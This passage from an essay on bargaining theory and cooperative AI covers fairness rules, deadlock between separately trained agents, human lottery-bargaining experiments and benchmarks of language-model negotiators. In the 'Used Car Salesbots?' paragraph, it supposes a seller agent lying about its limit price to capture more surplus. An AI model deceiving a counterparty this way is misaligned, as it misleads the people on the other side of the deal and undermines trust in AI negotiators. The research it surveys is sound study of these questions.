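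The arbitrator doesn't need to know the agents' utilities, but this is a limited advantage because the agents must know each other's. Otherwise agent 1 couldn't tell whether agent 2 had inflated its numbers. The protocol also works only if some relative utilitarian agreement gives every agent more than disagreement. If the agents can't use lotteries for the slot, the rule gives it to one of them, and the protocol offers no guarantee.

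Peitler proves that no protocol can avoid this gap completely. Suppose two risk-neutral agents are dividing a dollar. The relative utilitarian rule then permits any division, including giving the whole dollar to either agent. If a protocol could lead to either extreme, each agent could insist on the one that favours it. If both did so, both would get nothing, and neither could do better by backing down alone.

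### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Agents can also deadlock because they follow different fairness rules, each of which would work well if both agents followed it. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study companies that train their agents separately and deploy them without coordinating. In one game, two agents each choose B or S, and both get nothing if their choices differ.

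| Joint choice | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Sum | Product of expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A shared fair coin decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

An agent that maximises the sum plays B, while one that protects the worse-off agent plays S. Nash's rule selects the coin toss, and so does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because the toss gives each agent three quarters of its best outcome. The relative utilitarian rule and the ex post Nash rule rank B, S and the coin toss equally. If agent 1 maximises the sum and agent 2 protects the worse-off agent, agent 1 plays B, agent 2 plays S, and both get zero.

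Stastny and colleagues trained agents for repeated versions of this game and for a game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. In the coin game, the agents have to pick up some coins together, which produces the largest total but benefits one of them more. Other coins allow the disadvantaged agent to catch up. Some agents learned to maximise the total, and others the total minus a penalty for inequality. Both kinds punished a partner that seemed to be cheating.

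The table shows how well pairs of separately trained agents did in the coin game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two standards.

| Rule the first agent accepts | Second agent accepts only the total | Second agent accepts only the inequality penalty | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
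| Only the inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with the same rule did well. Agents with different rules scored either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which rule, probably because their positions in the game are unequal. If the disadvantaged agent expects to be allowed to catch up and its partner doesn't accept this, the partner treats catching up as cheating and punishes it. If the advantaged agent cares about inequality instead, it only offers a concession that its partner doesn't demand.

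Agents also clashed when they had no explicit fairness rule. Stastny and colleagues tested a learning method called LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other learns. In the game with B and S, different training runs led to different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, agents from different runs did cooperate.

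They propose to fix this by giving each agent a set of acceptable rules. When an agent notices its partner following another rule in the set, it picks a rule again at random instead of punishing the partner. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making the first agent flexible in this way raised the score to 0.91, and making only the second flexible raised it to 0.69.

An agent that accepts either rule, however, will end up following the one its stubborn partner prefers, so each company has a reason to build a stubborn agent and hope that the other doesn't. In the game with B and S, tossing a coin to choose between the rules gives expected utilities of 3 and 1.5. Nash's rule recommends that same outcome, so an agent committed to protecting the worse-off has no reason to see the coin toss as an even compromise.

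The two forms of Nash's rule could clash in the same way. If agent 1 uses the ex ante form and agent 2 uses the ex post form, agent 1 will propose a coin toss for the slot and agent 2 will propose the time-share. If neither gives way, both get nothing, which is worse for each than accepting the other's proposal. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might discuss the axioms behind their rules and agree on some of them first. Their experiments used small games in which each agent knew the other's rewards, so they do not show how agents would recognise an unfamiliar rule in a partner whose interests they had to guess.

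### How people bargain over chances

Psychologists and economists have long tested Nash's rule by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf reported one such experiment in 1979, in *Game-Theoretic Models and the Role of Information in Bargaining*. Each player had a separate cash prize, and the two bargained over how to divide the tickets. A player with 60 per cent of the tickets had a 60 per cent chance of winning their own prize. If the players didn't reach an agreement, neither won anything.

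The design makes each player's utility proportional to their share of the tickets, so attitudes to risk shouldn't matter. Nash's rule predicts an equal split even if one prize is much larger, because the size of the prize only changes the unit of utility. When players knew only their own prize, they did agree on nearly equal splits. When both knew both prizes and one was three times as large, they shifted towards giving more tickets to the player with the smaller prize. Equalising their expected winnings would have required a 75–25 split.

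These players were comparing amounts of money, which scale invariance rules out. The experiment therefore supports Nash's rule as a prediction only when people can't make that comparison. It also suggests that what agents reveal about their stakes can change the bargain even when it doesn't change the feasible set.

In 1988, J. Keith Murnighan, Roth and Françoise Schoumaker tested the effect of risk aversion itself by measuring players' caution before having them bargain. More cautious players tended to do worse when disagreement was the worst outcome, as the theory predicts, but this effect was small compared with players' tendency to settle on obvious splits. The later Maastricht experiment, described above, also fitted the theory only in part. People's attitudes to risk seem to affect how they bargain, but these results don't support using Nash's rule to predict the exact terms they agree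 on.

### Language models as negotiators

Companies can now have language models negotiate for them, but these models have no built-in bargaining rule. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, Bayesian agents and two language models released in 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents, which use the rules of probability to update their estimates of what others want, pushed hard for surplus and often refused offers. People made strategic concessions that reflected ideas of fairness. The language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers.

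Total surplus could be similar despite these differences, so an operator who looked only at the total might miss that one side's agent was accepting almost anything. In the alternating-offers model, an agent that never refuses has no bargaining power, because the proposer has no reason to offer it more than the minimum.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language models with private information bargain over supply contracts, and compared them with a Bayesian benchmark that reaches agreement within two rounds whenever both sides can gain. More capable models captured more of the available surplus and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal. It is therefore risky to generalise from GPT-4o to the much stronger models that companies use now.

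*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tests bargaining between models with a simple measure of fairness. One model acts as the seller and another as the buyer, and each knows its own limit price. In every round, both submit a price and a written message, and both get zero if they run out of rounds. Nash's rule picks the price halfway between the two limits. For example, if the seller of a kilogram of rice would accept $1.50 and the buyer would pay $2.70, the price should be $2.10, and each gains 60 cents. But the agents can lie in their messages. A seller that convinced the buyer its limit was $1.90 could get the apparently fair price of $2.30 and gain 80 cents.

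*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) puts language models in a market with negotiators that use fixed rules, search, optimisation or learning. It includes nine models of up to 70 billion parameters from three families: Llama, Qwen and distilled DeepSeek-R1. Each model played 40 simulated days in each of two roles. A model that took longer than 90 seconds to reply could retry twice before it forfeited the day. A slow agent therefore risks a breakdown, and in the alternating-offers model that risk would weaken its position.

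In these four tests, the agents were uncertain about what the other side wanted or would accept, but each side's gain appears to have been fixed once they agreed on a price or a trade. The tests therefore provide no direct evidence about whether language models would choose a coin toss over a time-share, insure a risk-averse partner against a small batch, or honor the result of a lottery they had lost.
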